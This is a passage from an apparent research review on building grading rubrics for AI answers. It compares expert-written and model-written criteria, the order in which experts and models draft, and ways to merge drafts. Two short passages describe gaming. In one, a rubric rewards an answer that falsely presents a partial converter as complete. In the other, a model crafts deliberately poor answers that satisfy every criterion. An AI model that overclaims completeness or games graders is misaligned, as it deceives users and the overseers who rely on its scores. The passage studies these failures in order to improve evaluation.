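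Rubrics from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, did raise average accuracy, to 70.4% for Tulu3 and 78.4% for Qwen3-8B. One possible explanation is that a grader that writes its own rubric adds no new knowledge, so its criteria leave out whatever it would overlook in an answer. But the larger model may also just write clearer criteria, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

A model can also make criteria written by experts worse. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for research agents, which search the web and write long reports. People wrote all 2,593 criteria for its 101 questions, because the researchers worried that experts who only check a model's rubric would anchor on it. In one experiment, a language model (the paper doesn't say which) expanded each criterion with qualifiers and examples. Agreement between the grader and human annotators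 fell by 15 to 20 points out of 100, and by nearly 22 in the worst case. The baseline figures are those of Gemini-2.5-Pro. Short examples in the experts' own criteria raised agreement by 1 to 4 points.

Here the list already contained all the requirements, so the damage came from distorting them rather than omitting any. If the annotators marked the answers against the original wording, part of the drop means only that the expanded criteria were different. That is still a problem for any workflow in which a model polishes an expert's finished list.

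### Which criteria models miss

Karkehabadi and colleagues had their full system, which searches the documents in several ways, draft criteria for one legal task. They then sorted the remaining misses, using a stricter judge than in the main test. Of these, 40% lacked a name or a figure, 20% needed knowledge from outside the documents, and 15% were checks on the finished memo as a whole. The other 25% were in the pool of drafts, but under the wrong type of search. A single task can't establish how common each kind is, but the same kinds appear elsewhere, and RubricBench adds another, honesty about what an answer can't deliver.

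Missing exact figures look like the easiest gap to fix. One of the lawyers' criteria requires the executive summary to give the total contract value of $43.2 million. A criterion that required only "the contract value" would pass a summary with the wrong number. The model can write the more specific version without legal expertise, but it has to find the number. On the same legal task, part of the problem was that the software had dropped tables from the documents before the model read them. Restoring the tables raised strict coverage from 68.4% to 76.3%.

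Finance poses a further difficulty because the right figure changes over time. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol web search and a programming tool to work out each expected value as of a fixed date. They then had Claude Opus 5 reopen the sources and redo the calculations. They counted an expert criterion as covered only if the model-written rubric also had the expert's expected value. By this standard, their system covered more expert criteria on three finance benchmarks than any other method they tested.

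Implicit domain requirements are harder because nothing in the question points to them. Examples include the paracetamol warning and the emergency steps that Qwen3-14B left out for the woman in labour. Dhole and Agichtein found that showing a model expert rubrics for similar questions helps somewhat. However, experts must write those rubrics first.

Models that answer questions have a similar weakness. In ResearchRubrics, 45–50% of the failures of three research agents from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity involved unstated requirements or synthesizing information. The agents were much better at writing clearly and finding facts that the question asked for. These are 2025 systems, and the study did not ask them to write rubrics. Still, if a drafting model and a policy both tend to miss unstated requirements, the rubric will leave out the requirements on which the policy most needs correcting.

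Synthesis also has to be checked across the whole answer. For instance, a criterion might require that a report draw its studies together into a conclusion, or that a memo's recommendation follow from the risks it lists. An answer can fail such a criterion even if all its facts are right. Prompts that tell a model to split a question into small, separately checkable parts may discourage these criteria, since they don't apply to any single part.

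In RubricBench, the model-written rubrics' most harmful omissions concern honesty about limits. One user asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and wants it "to handle all the cases". No program can realistically do that. The human rubric requires the answer to admit this, define which queries it supports, and provide code for those. The model-written rubric requires the code to handle "all the cases" and checks for particular libraries, such as JSqlParser, that the user never mentioned.

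One of the two answers presents a partial converter as complete. The other explains the problem and offers code for a limited set of queries. The human rubric scores the second answer higher, but the model's rubric scores the first higher, so a policy trained on the model's rubric would earn more reward for the false claim than for the honest answer.

Refusals show the same reversal. One request in the benchmark is for a fetishistic description of a real singer's body. The human rubric requires a refusal, while the model's rubric checks whether the answer includes the details. Gemini-3-Flash, using OpenRubric, was right on 25.3% of safety pairs with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones. A rubric writer that starts by listing what the user asked for will produce criteria that a refusal fails. Safety makes up only 7% of the benchmark, or about 80 pairs, but the gap is too large to be explained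 by chance.

### When experts would also disagree

A model's rubric can differ from an expert's without being wrong. Zhang and colleagues count a model's criterion as a hallucination if it matches nothing in the human rubric, even if the consensus rule had removed the same requirement from one annotator's draft. Qian and colleagues looked for valid criteria that the experts had not written and found that GLM-4.7-Flash produced some, at a rate of 10% with one judge and 22% with the other.

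Experts can also have good reasons to want different criteria. Lee and colleagues point out that financial institutions work under different compliance rules, use different data and define material risk differently, so the same question may need a different rubric at each one. Some of RubricBench's examples of model failure are also debatable. In one, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate and not to calculate anything from a guess. Many people would prefer an answer that asks for the rate and also shows the result at 3%, clearly labelled as an example.

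Coverage figures are therefore hard to interpret without a human comparison. CheckEval's 53.8% would be close to human performance if a second team of annotators reproduced only 60% of the first team's criteria, but poor if they reproduced 90%. RubricBench reports how often its matching model agrees with people on whether two criteria match, but not how often two annotators write the same criteria.

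The accuracy results weaken this defence. If the model's rubrics reflected different but equally good priorities, the accuracy of people using them should not have fallen from 92% to 61%. The preference labels also come from people, so some of that fall could reflect human tastes that the annotators share, but shared taste is a less convincing explanation for rewarding a false claim of completeness.

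The most favourable evidence for model-written rubrics comes from *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which did include a human baseline. It tested rubrics for grading AI agents that try to reproduce the experiments in research papers. For each paper in *PaperBench* (2025), a well-known benchmark of this kind, two research engineers draft a rubric and one of the paper's authors checks it, which takes many tens of hours. Hong and colleagues tried two models and four ways of generating rubrics. In the best setting, scores from the model-written rubrics agreed with scores from the reference rubrics nearly as well as the human baseline did.

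The task probably helps, since a paper describes much of what a successful reproduction has to contain. Overlap between the criteria improved less than agreement between the scores, and two rubrics can give similar scores when they are applied to answers that lack the same things. Hong and colleagues also found that the model-written rubrics were too fine-grained, adapted poorly to the paper's field and tended to give high scores. Missing criteria would raise scores, but so would a large number of easy criteria.

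## What changes when experts write criteria before seeing the model's draft?

Experts usually start work on a rubric after a model has drafted the criteria. For *Xpertbench* (2026), ByteDance's set of 1,346 professional tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted each rubric from the task and an expert's reference answer. An expert then developed the draft into a final list of usually 15 to 40 criteria, and at least one other expert reviewed it. The reference answer added some expert knowledge that did not depend on the model's draft, but only what its writer had included.

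Having experts write criteria before they see the model's draft helps only if they think of criteria they would not have added to the draft. The evidence that they do is indirect, and some of it suggests the opposite.

### Writing, locking and comparing

The procedure has five steps:

1. The expert reads the question and any sources, such as a clinical guideline or a set of contracts. The model works from the same material in a separate session, and neither sees the other's list.
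2. The expert writes one requirement per line and gives each a weight.
3. The software locks the list by saving a copy that nobody can edit.
4. The expert opens the model's draft.
5. The expert, or a colleague who wrote neither list, compares the two and decides what goes into the final rubric. A record shows who proposed each criterion, what happened to it and why.

For the paracetamol question, the record might look like this:

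| Criterion | Expert's list | Model's list | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single dose of 500 mg to 1 g | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| At least 4 hours between doses | No | Yes | Keep (the expert forgot it) |
| No more than 4 g in 24 hours | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| No other products containing paracetamol, such as cold and flu remedies | Yes | No | Keep (the model forgot it) |
| Take the tablets with food | No | Yes | Reject (unnecessary) |

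The final rubric has four criteria, one of which came only from the expert and one only from the model. If the expert had started from the model's draft, they would have approved three criteria, deleted one, and might have added the warning. Nobody could tell from the record whether the expert would have thought of the dosing interval unprompted. Separate lists preserve that information, and their overlap can be used to estimate how many requirements both the expert and the model missed.

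### The seven steps of BusinessCaseBench

The fullest worked example comes from Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*. Their benchmark, BusinessCaseBench, has 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. Each case comes with a solution written for instructors, and an automated pipeline turned the relevant part of that solution into a rubric of equally weighted criteria. To check the rubrics and the grading, three people with experience of marking business-school work went through seven steps for each question:

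1. They judged whether the question and the instructor's solution were usable.
2. They wrote their own rubric, with at least three criteria, before seeing any answer or the automated rubric.
3. They saw a model's answer for the first time and marked it against their own rubric.
4. They saw the automated rubric and rated it *acceptable*, *mainly acceptable* or *unacceptable*.
5. They saw the automated marks and rated those on the same scale.
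6. They compared the two rubrics side by side and called them strongly aligned, divergent but valid, or divergent and invalid.
7. They compared the two scores and chose the one they preferred or called them equivalent.

Patel and colleagues call this staged unblinding, because the annotators see each automated output only after committing to their own version. The published statistics cover ten assignments that all three annotators completed. Their rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two annotators' rubrics for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. The automated scores correlated at 0.54 with the human ones. Once the annotators saw the automated rubrics, they rated all of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. They also rated 96% of the rubric pairs strongly aligned or divergent but valid.

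These approvals are stronger evidence than approvals from reviewers who start with the draft. Each annotator had just worked through the question and had a list to compare with the automated one, so they had a fair chance of noticing a serious omission.

But ten rubrics is a small sample. Even if a reviewer accepts all ten, the true share of unacceptable rubrics could be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Using three annotators makes each verdict more reliable but doesn't add rubrics. The correlation is also imprecise. Its 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.76 even if the scores were 30 independent pairs, which they aren't, because they cover the same ten answers.

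A larger sample would still not show that the rubrics were complete, because an annotator could reasonably call a rubric mainly acceptable if it had eleven good criteria and lacked a twelfth. The label "divergent but valid" also fits two lists that each contain something important the other lacks. Both are overall ratings, so neither measures the share of an annotator's criteria that the automated rubric contained. Matching the 30 rubrics the annotators already wrote against the ten automated ones, criterion by criterion, would measure that share.

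Automated scores averaged 6.4 percentage points higher than the annotators' scores. This is weak evidence that the automated rubrics lacked some of the harder requirements, because a lenient grader would have the same effect. Human and automated scores fell within ten points of each other 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for pairs of annotators, so much of the disagreement was ordinary variation between graders.

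The annotators were also less independent than the blinding suggests. They could read the instructor's solution throughout, which the pipeline had also used to build its rubrics. If the instructor overlooked a legal risk in a merger, the automated rubric would omit it, and an annotator working from the solution could easily miss it too. Patel and colleagues also used the human rubrics only to check the automated ones, not to add criteria to them. The first four steps of their protocol are a good model for writing rubrics, but a method for reconciling the rubrics would have to come from another source.

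### Does it matter who goes first?

The best experimental evidence on whether experts should answer before seeing a model's output comes from medical diagnosis. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 US doctors on up to six written cases each. The doctors worked with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had prompted to compare its reasoning with theirs. In the trial, 27 doctors saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then saw the model's output and could revise their answers.

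The AI-first group scored 85% and the doctor-first group 82%, up from 75% before they saw the model's output. The 3.0-point difference between the groups had a 95% interval of −1.7 to 7.6, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But the AI-first group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps (interval 1.1 to 16). If seeing the model's answer first had badly narrowed the doctors' thinking, that group would more likely have done worse.

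Seeing the AI's answer first is more likely to help with diagnosis than with rubric writing. The trial's form asked for up to three diagnoses and three next steps, and the model working alone averaged 87%, so a doctor who simply adopted its suggestions would have done well. An expert who adopts everything in a good draft rubric also adopts its gaps. Coverage depends on how many valid points the expert and the model raise between them, but the trial measured only how good the doctors' answers were.

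The trial eases one practical worry about locking, that experts who have committed to a list may resist good ideas from the model. In the doctor-first group, where doctors committed to an answer before seeing the model's output, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. The doctors already had full marks in 61 cases, so scores rose in about 60% of the cases where they could.

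In a later analysis of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that GPT-4's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the doctor's answer first, and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. This happened even though the prompt told the model to ignore the doctor's input. Newer models may follow that instruction better, but it is safer to generate the draft in a session without the expert's list. Otherwise the two lists will seem to confirm each other when the model has only copied the expert.

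*AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions for clinicians, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. The study concerned wrong advice, whereas a draft rubric that omits a criterion may contain no wrong statement, so an expert has even less to alert them to the problem.

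In 1958, Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block compared groups of four people who brainstormed together with sets of four who worked alone and pooled their lists afterwards. The pooled lists contained nearly twice as many different ideas. This result is weaker evidence for independent drafting than it seems, though it is often cited in its favor. In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced most of the groups' shortfall to people having to wait while others spoke, which doesn't happen to someone reading a written draft.

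In a closer parallel from memory research, Norman Slamecka had people memorise lists of words in 1968, then gave some of them part of the list as a reminder. Those given the reminder recalled fewer of the remaining words than those who weren't. An expert looking at eight correct criteria may similarly struggle to think of a ninth. But recalling a memorised word is much simpler than working out what a good medical answer requires, so the study offers a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure the effect on experts.

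### What reviewers change in a model's draft

Studies of experts editing model-written rubrics examine the relevant task but lack a comparison group. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft rubrics for judging fixes to 50 software bugs at Google. They gave the model a description of each bug and the fix that engineers had used. One developer then edited each draft, and another checked the edits. The editing instructions included making sure the rubric captured everything a fix needed.

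The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts. They deleted material from 39, modified parts of 14 and added to only 3. Their most common reason for an edit, which applied to 31 rubrics, was that the draft required something a correct fix didn't need. In 10 rubrics, they loosened criteria that would have accepted only fixes similar to the original.

Shi and colleagues concluded that the model tends to write too many criteria rather than leave out needed ones. That may be right, especially since a bug fix has fewer requirements than a medical answer and the model was shown a correct fix. But the developers would also have deleted far more criteria than they added if the drafts had gaps they didn't notice. Clinicians in the CLR-voyance study deleted far more than they added too, and it is just as hard to tell there whether the drafts had few gaps or the clinicians missed them.

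The coverage results make it unlikely that drafts in general are nearly complete. If the software drafts had gaps as large as those in the due-diligence tests, many more than three of them would have needed additions. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but anchoring would produce few additions despite substantial gaps.

The later parts of the software study also could not have exposed missing criteria. Three people judged 115 fixes using the edited rubrics, and a model then judged the same fixes. Its agreement with the human consensus, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.38 with the unedited drafts and 0.57 with the edited rubrics. The edits changed the grades, mainly by leading the model to reject fewer valid fixes. But the human judges had also used the edited rubrics, which gave those rubrics an advantage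 in the comparison. Any requirement missing from the edited rubrics was also missing from the standard used to check them.

Some of the deletions may have created gaps. The developers removed a requirement that code changes be minimal because they considered it unnecessary. In 9 of the 34 cases where the human judges later disagreed about a fix, they disagreed about whether to accept changes beyond the bug itself. The same issue accounted for 9 of the model's 25 disagreements with the consensus. Shi and colleagues now propose a general rule that a fix with unnecessary changes is invalid. A requirement that seems unnecessary in one draft can matter across many, which is a good reason to record why someone deleted it.

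*Modeling Rater Judgments on AI-Aided Rubrics*, a 2026 conference study, comes closer to the question by comparing rubrics that people wrote with and without AI support. Ten experts rated 30 rubrics of each kind, and a statistical model separated rubric quality from rater strictness. The abstract reports substantial differences in perceived quality, but not which group did better. In any case, perceived quality is a poor guide to coverage, because raters can admire a clear, well-organised rubric without noticing what it lacks. The study also varied whether people used AI, whereas a test of expert-first writing would use AI in both conditions and change only whether the expert or the model drafts first.

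No published study appears to have randomly assigned experts to write criteria before or after seeing a model's draft. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that drafts and refines rubrics automatically, recommends that experts always review the result, and leaves the best way to combine human and AI work to future research. In a simple trial, researchers could take rubrics that experts consider complete, remove a few important criteria from each, and present the rest as drafts. One group of experts would edit the drafts, and another would write their own lists before seeing them. Researchers would then compare the share of the removed criteria that each group restored.

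### Criteria that experts discover by reading answers

The main objection to writing criteria first is that people often don't know what they want until they see some answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied people using a model to help evaluate other models' outputs. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to work out their criteria. Grading led them to change or refine their criteria, which the paper calls criteria drift. One participant could refine a criterion only after grading several outputs.

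People who use model-written criteria also notice gaps this way. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) tested Attune, a tool that derives scoring criteria from a set of texts. Its users rarely deleted criteria, but four of them added some after reading individual texts. One user, scoring medical cases with a criterion for blood loss, added the patient's age after noticing that losing blood is more dangerous for children. Another, scoring essays, added criteria for opening hooks and grammatical errors. So people can still add to a draft they have already seen if something concrete prompts them.

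In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) had experts and ordinary users in nutrition and mathematics teaching write criteria for three tasks in their field, first from the question alone and then after reading a model's output. Five language models did the same. The experts often wrote their fact-based criteria, such as those meant to prevent misconceptions, when they had seen only the question. The ordinary users cared more about whether an answer was easy to use, and the models' criteria were mainly procedural checks of the task's requirements.

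After reading the outputs, the experts wrote new criteria in response to errors, and the ordinary users in response to gaps, while the models did neither. But the lists also became more alike, because everyone started writing criteria about features of the outputs. Answers can therefore anchor an expert just as a model's draft can. If five answers to the paracetamol question all discuss doses and liver damage, an expert who reads them first may write careful criteria on those topics and never think of cold remedies.

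Experts can get the benefits of writing criteria both before and after reading answers if they write one list from the question, lock it, read some answers, and write a second list of additions before opening the model's draft. BusinessCaseBench shows that part of this order is practical, since its annotators marked an answer against their own rubric before they saw the automated one. For writing rubrics, experts would also need to be allowed to add criteria at that point.

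Keeping the additions on a separate list can also help catch criteria that fit one answer too closely. Suppose an answer tells the user to take "two tablets every four hours", which is 12 tablets, or 6 g, over 24 hours. An expert who sees this mistake might add a criterion that forbids the exact phrase, when the real requirement is that the whole schedule stays within the daily limit. The person reconciling the lists can see that the criterion was written in response to an answer and check whether it should be more general.

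The answers are most useful when they vary in quality and come from different sources, including people where possible. If they all come from the model that drafted the rubric, they will probably omit the same things as the draft, and most people notice a false statement more easily than a missing one.

### Experts leave things out too

An expert who writes criteria independently can still miss things. Before the main study by Shi and colleagues, three members of their team each wrote their own rubrics for five bugs, using the bug reports and the correct fixes. Each person then judged the same 52 proposed fixes as valid or invalid. When they used their own rubrics, their agreement was only 0.31 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. They disagreed about the cause of the bug, unnecessary changes, and requirements beyond making the code work. When two people used the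 same rubric, agreement ranged from 0.53 to 0.84. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the rubrics, each of which reflected one person's view of what mattered.

The BusinessCaseBench annotators had similar trouble, although they worked from the same solution. In one case, the three annotators' scores for a single answer ranged from 0% to 100%. A developer who had hired only one of them would not have seen this disagreement.

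This is a strong argument for having two experts write separate lists, ideally experts with different backgrounds. A pharmacist, who sees what people buy with their painkillers, may think of cold remedies when a hospital doctor does not. Two doctors from the same department would be more likely to forget the same things.

Some benchmarks already have experts work separately. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik et al., 2026), a Microsoft test of how well AI systems understand office documents, has 120 professional questions with about 45 criteria each. For the supply chain, manufacturing and accounting questions, experts from one organisation wrote the questions and reference answers, and experts from another wrote the rubrics, so that the rubric writers wouldn't anchor on the first group's view of the problem. For another set of questions, two experts answered separately, then the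 second combined both answers, and the criteria came from the combined answer. Neither arrangement involves hiding a model's draft, but both protect independent judgement in the same way.

### Combining the lists without losing criteria

The rule for combining experts' lists can undo the benefit of writing them separately. Suppose two experts list 12 criteria each and have 8 in common. RubricBench kept only consensus criteria, and a strict version of that rule would leave 8. Keeping everything would give 16, some of them probably matters of personal taste. The reason to hire a second expert is to find criteria that one expert alone would miss, so the eight that only one expert listed are worth reviewing individually. The other expert can be shown each one and asked whether an answer that didn't meet it would be worse, because people often recognise a good requirement that they did not think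 of.

When experts consider criteria that only the model proposed, they are again reviewing a draft and may approve a plausible line too readily. Because their own list is already locked, this mistake adds an unnecessary criterion instead of losing a necessary one. Unnecessary criteria still harm grades, so the person reconciling the lists has to be willing to reject them.

Experts' criteria also need editing. Shaik and colleagues found that their experts wrote good questions and answers, but needed several attempts to write criteria that a model could apply reliably. Some criteria repeated each other, some combined two requirements, and some made sense only alongside the reference answer. "States downloads should be blocked", for example, doesn't specify which downloads or on which devices. The revised version requires blocking access to sensitive documents on devices that don't comply with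 the security rules.

In their process, a model only flags possible faults in each criterion, and an expert decides whether to keep, modify, split, merge or delete it. An independent reviewer then repeats the check on the new version. Most rubrics needed two or three rounds. Leaving the rewriting to an expert is sensible, since Sharma and colleagues found that letting a model expand experts' criteria made grading less reliable. However, none of the five options adds a requirement, so the process can't supply criteria missing from the original list.

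An editor is most likely to lose a good criterion when merging the locked lists. "No more than 4 g in 24 hours" and "no other products containing paracetamol" both concern the daily limit, so an editor looking for duplicates might combine them into "stays within the daily limit". An answer that never mentions other products containing paracetamol, such as cold remedies, would then pass. A reviewer can easily catch this before anyone uses the rubric by checking that the final version still requires what each locked criterion required, or that the record gives a reason for dropping it.

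## What does merging drafts from different models add?

A language model can draft a rubric in seconds, so developers can collect many drafts for the same question and merge them. Merged drafts contain more of the experts' criteria than single drafts do. The published studies don't compare drafts from several model families with an equal number from one, so it is unknown how much of that gain comes from mixing families. Choosing which criteria to keep is harder than finding more of them. In one study of legal tasks, the pooled drafts contained 87.6% of the experts' criteria, but an automatic shortlist of 60 criteria contained only 34.9%.

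### From several drafts to one rubric

Each model writes its list of grading criteria in a separate session, from the same question and sources. The lists then go into one pool. A program or another model removes duplicates and deals with contradictions, and a selection step cuts the pool to a usable length.

As with experts' lists, removing duplicates can delete a criterion that merging was meant to find. Suppose one paracetamol draft gives the 4 g daily maximum and another says that this limit covers every product containing the drug. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told the merging model to combine two criteria only if their meaning and scope are identical, and to keep them separate if one is more specific. That rule would keep both lines. The filter in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) drops a new criterion if an existing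 one covers at least 70% of its meaning, or if one is a broader or narrower version of the other. A model following that rule would probably drop whichever line came later, so if the general limit came first, the rubric would lose the warning that it applies to every product containing paracetamol.

Keeping near-duplicates is also a problem, because the rubric then counts the same requirement several times. With the warning added at a weight of 4, an answer that omits it scores 8/12, or 0.67. Suppose the merged rubric also has "no more than eight 500 mg tablets a day" and "one or two tablets at a time", each with a weight of 3. These repeat the daily maximum and the single dose, and the same answer now scores 14/18, or 0.78. The duplicates have unintentionally cut the warning's share of the total weight from 33% to 22%.

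Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) defend some repetition in *Many Voices, One Reward*, a study of rubrics written from several points of view. They argue that a requirement may be important if several drafts include it. That is sometimes true, but drafts also repeat a requirement because it is obvious.

Contradictions between drafts need more care. One draft might accept a single dose of up to 1 g for the 50 kg user, while another caps it at 750 mg because it wrongly applies the rule for adults under 50 kg. Fu and colleagues tried a merging prompt that deletes both criteria when two contradict each other, which would leave this rubric with no criterion for the dose. Li and colleagues' prompt includes instructions for settling differences in wording and weight, but none for contradictory criteria. Checking the source, here the health service's guidance, would resolve the contradiction. If the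 sources don't cover the point, an expert has to decide.

Models have not been good at removing duplicate criteria. *Rubricon*, the automatic system mentioned earlier, asked a model several times which criteria were duplicates. Distinct requirements were lost when it deleted every criterion flagged in any of the calls, but duplicates remained when it deleted only those flagged in all of them. When Fu and colleagues had a model consolidate pooled criteria, the rubrics became 5 to 15 points worse at telling good answers from bad ones on two benchmarks. Their prompt also told the model to delete contradictory criteria and limit the rubric to 20 lines, so removing duplicates may not have caused all of the decline.

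### Merging across families in a training experiment

RubricHub is a set of about 110,000 questions with model-written rubrics. Its pipeline comes closest to this remedy because it merges drafts from different developers' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each drafting model receives the question, a reference answer and a list of principles for good rubrics. After the merge, a model compares two high-scoring answers and writes stricter criteria that might separate them. The finished rubrics for medical and writing questions average more than 30 criteria.

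To see what each stage contributed, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model, on rubrics from successively more complete versions of the pipeline. They then tested the trained models on two medical benchmarks:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with a plain prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| + principles and a reference answer | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| + drafts merged from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
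| + stricter criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Merging drafts added 1.2 points on HealthBench and 1.5 on LLMEval-Med, roughly half as much as the better prompt did. The scores have no error margins, and they can easily differ a little between two training runs with the same rubrics.

Even if the gain is real, mixing model families may not have caused it. The merged rubrics drew on more drafts than the unmerged ones, and extra drafts from GPT-5.1 alone might have worked just as well. The experiment also measured how well a trained model answered medical questions, so it can't show how many missing criteria the second family supplied.

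A larger gain in the same study has the same problem. Li and colleagues regenerated the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical training questions, and the HealthBench score of the model trained on them rose from 47.7 to 62.1. But besides being merged, the new rubrics used different drafting models and prompts and differed in difficulty. Merging added little in the stage-by-stage test, so most of the 14-point gain probably came from the other changes.

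### Different families or simply more drafts?

A fair test would give each arrangement the same number of drafts. *FORUM* (2026) did this for a different task, in which models read a description of an object and draw a box around it in an image. Three samples from one Qwen model scored 50.4 when combined, three Qwen models of different sizes scored 52.5, and three models from different families scored 54.6. The models in the mixed trio were slightly weaker individually, averaging 49.2 against 50.0 for the Qwen trio, but their errors coincided less often.

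That is encouraging for mixed drafts, but combining criteria works differently from combining boxes. The image system looks for the box the models agree on, so the other models can outvote one model's mistake, while a merged rubric gains most from a criterion that only one model proposed. Using families with different omissions should help there too, but the image result doesn't show by how much.

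Writing a rubric is similar to listing every good answer to an open question. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models from four families on that task, with requests such as telling a joke or finding a way to remember a formula. They scored each list of 50 answers by the total quality of its distinct answers, as a percentage of the best possible total. On a set of real user requests, the best single model scored 23.8%, and taking 25 answers from each of the two best models gave 25.6%. On a smaller curated set, where the two best models came from different families (Qwen and Llama), the same split lowered the score from 47.0% to 45.6%. The pair used on the real requests came from a single family.

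With hindsight, picking the best model for each request would have helped much more, scoring 33.0% on the user requests and 59.6% on the curated set. Developers rarely know in advance which model will do best on a given question, which gives them a reason to draft with several. The result also shows that a fixed-length list can get worse when a second model's items replace the first model's. A rubric pool can keep every model's items until someone has to shorten it.

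### One model in five roles

Developers can also get varied drafts from a single model by asking it to write from different points of view. Fu and colleagues had one model write criteria as a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. In each role, the model saw the question and a sample answer, usually wrote three to seven criteria, and weighted them from 1 to 3. A program pooled the lists and removed only exact duplicates.

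In one example, somebody asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The rubric from an ordinary prompt requires the answer to list and describe all the companies, which no single answer could do properly. The five-role rubric gives credit for admitting that the request is impractical, limiting its scope and offering a method instead. The model-written rubric for database code in RubricBench lacked this kind of honesty requirement. However, exact matching left two overlapping criteria in the five-role rubric, both with the top weight, that give credit for saying the request is too broad.

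Fu and colleagues included the control that the family comparison lacks. They ran the ordinary prompt five times and pooled the results, so that the role-based drafts had to beat an equal number of repeated ones. The drafting model was Qwen2.5-3B, a very small open model, and it saw a sample answer in all three conditions. The scores show how often the rubric ranked correct answers above incorrect ones:

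| Drafts | RewardBench-2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| Five drafts from the same prompt | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| Five drafts from different roles | 51.2% | 55.1% |

With Qwen2.5-3B, repeating the prompt added about 4 points, and giving each draft a different role added another 7 to 10. Larger models also improved with roles. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, rose from 64.4% to 74.5% on RewardBench-2, but that comparison was with a single draft, so the gain includes any benefit from repeated drafts, which might be greater for a larger model than for Qwen2.5-3B.

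Some of the improvement may come from fewer ties rather than from filling in missing requirements. Each JudgeBench pair has one correct answer, so guessing would score 50%, but the single-draft rubrics scored 40.9%, probably because many pairs tied and ties counted as wrong. A longer and more varied list of criteria produces fewer ties, even if the added criteria aren't very good.

The training results suggest that the roles mainly added requirements about communication and following instructions. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for 2,000 everyday questions, using either five roles or a single prompt, and a Qwen2.5-3B model was trained on each set. On the hardest part of HealthBench, the model trained on five-role rubrics scored 32.1, compared with 28.7 for the one trained on single-prompt rubrics. Most of the gain came from communication quality (55.1 versus 43.0) and following instructions (42.0 versus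 35.5). Accuracy was slightly lower (24.3 versus 25.8), and so was completeness (18.7 versus 19.5).

The roles seem to have improved how the model explained things more than what it included, which makes sense because they included an educator and a linguist. Asking GPT-4o to write as a subject expert can bring out knowledge it would otherwise not use, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. The training questions were also general, and rubrics for medical questions might have produced a different pattern.

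Fu and colleagues tested how easily a model can game single-prompt and five-role rubrics. Qwen2.5-3B wrote one rubric of each kind for each of 400 questions. GPT-4o then tried to write an answer that met every criterion in a rubric but was poor in all other respects, and afterwards rated the answers' overall quality from 0 to 10. If a rubric has few gaps, even a deliberately bad answer that meets its criteria should be fairly good. Fu and colleagues concluded that gaps in the single-prompt rubrics let poor answers score well.

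This test is a sensible way to look for missing criteria, and the same kind of answer can be used to repair a rubric. But it didn't compare the five-role rubrics with five repeated drafts, so they may have done better because they were longer. It also didn't include a separate check that the answers met every criterion. GPT-4o both wrote and rated the answers, so a requirement that it overlooks would affect neither step.

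### Different ways of searching the documents

When a task comes with documents, a model can also vary where it looks. In the due-diligence study, Karkehabadi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol draft criteria by five routes:

- reading the task and documents freely, four times over
- going through the contracts one provision at a time
- following each person, company or other entity from document to document
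- starting from individual facts and checking whether the finished analysis should mention them
- returning to criteria already drafted and restoring missing figures, dates and clause numbers

Following an entity across documents can reveal requirements that a simple reading misses. In the researchers' example, the main text of a document mentions seven retention awards worth $1.85 million, but an attached schedule lists six worth $1.775 million. A model that reads only the main text might require the answer to state $1.85 million, while one that compares the two can require the answer to point out the discrepancy, which is much more useful to a buyer.

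Adding new routes improved the drafts far more than doing additional work along existing ones. The table gives the changes in percentage points, where *F*<sub>1</sub> again combines coverage and precision:

| Change | Coverage | *F*<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Search by contract provision | +10 | +5 |
| Follow entities across documents | +9 | +5 |
| Start from stated facts | +6 | +2 |
| All the extra sampling along existing routes | +1.5 | −7 |

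The extra sampling found almost nothing new, and it lowered *F*<sub>1</sub> by filling the pool with criteria that the lawyers hadn't written. This fits RubricBench's finding that generating more rubrics with the same method did not improve grading.

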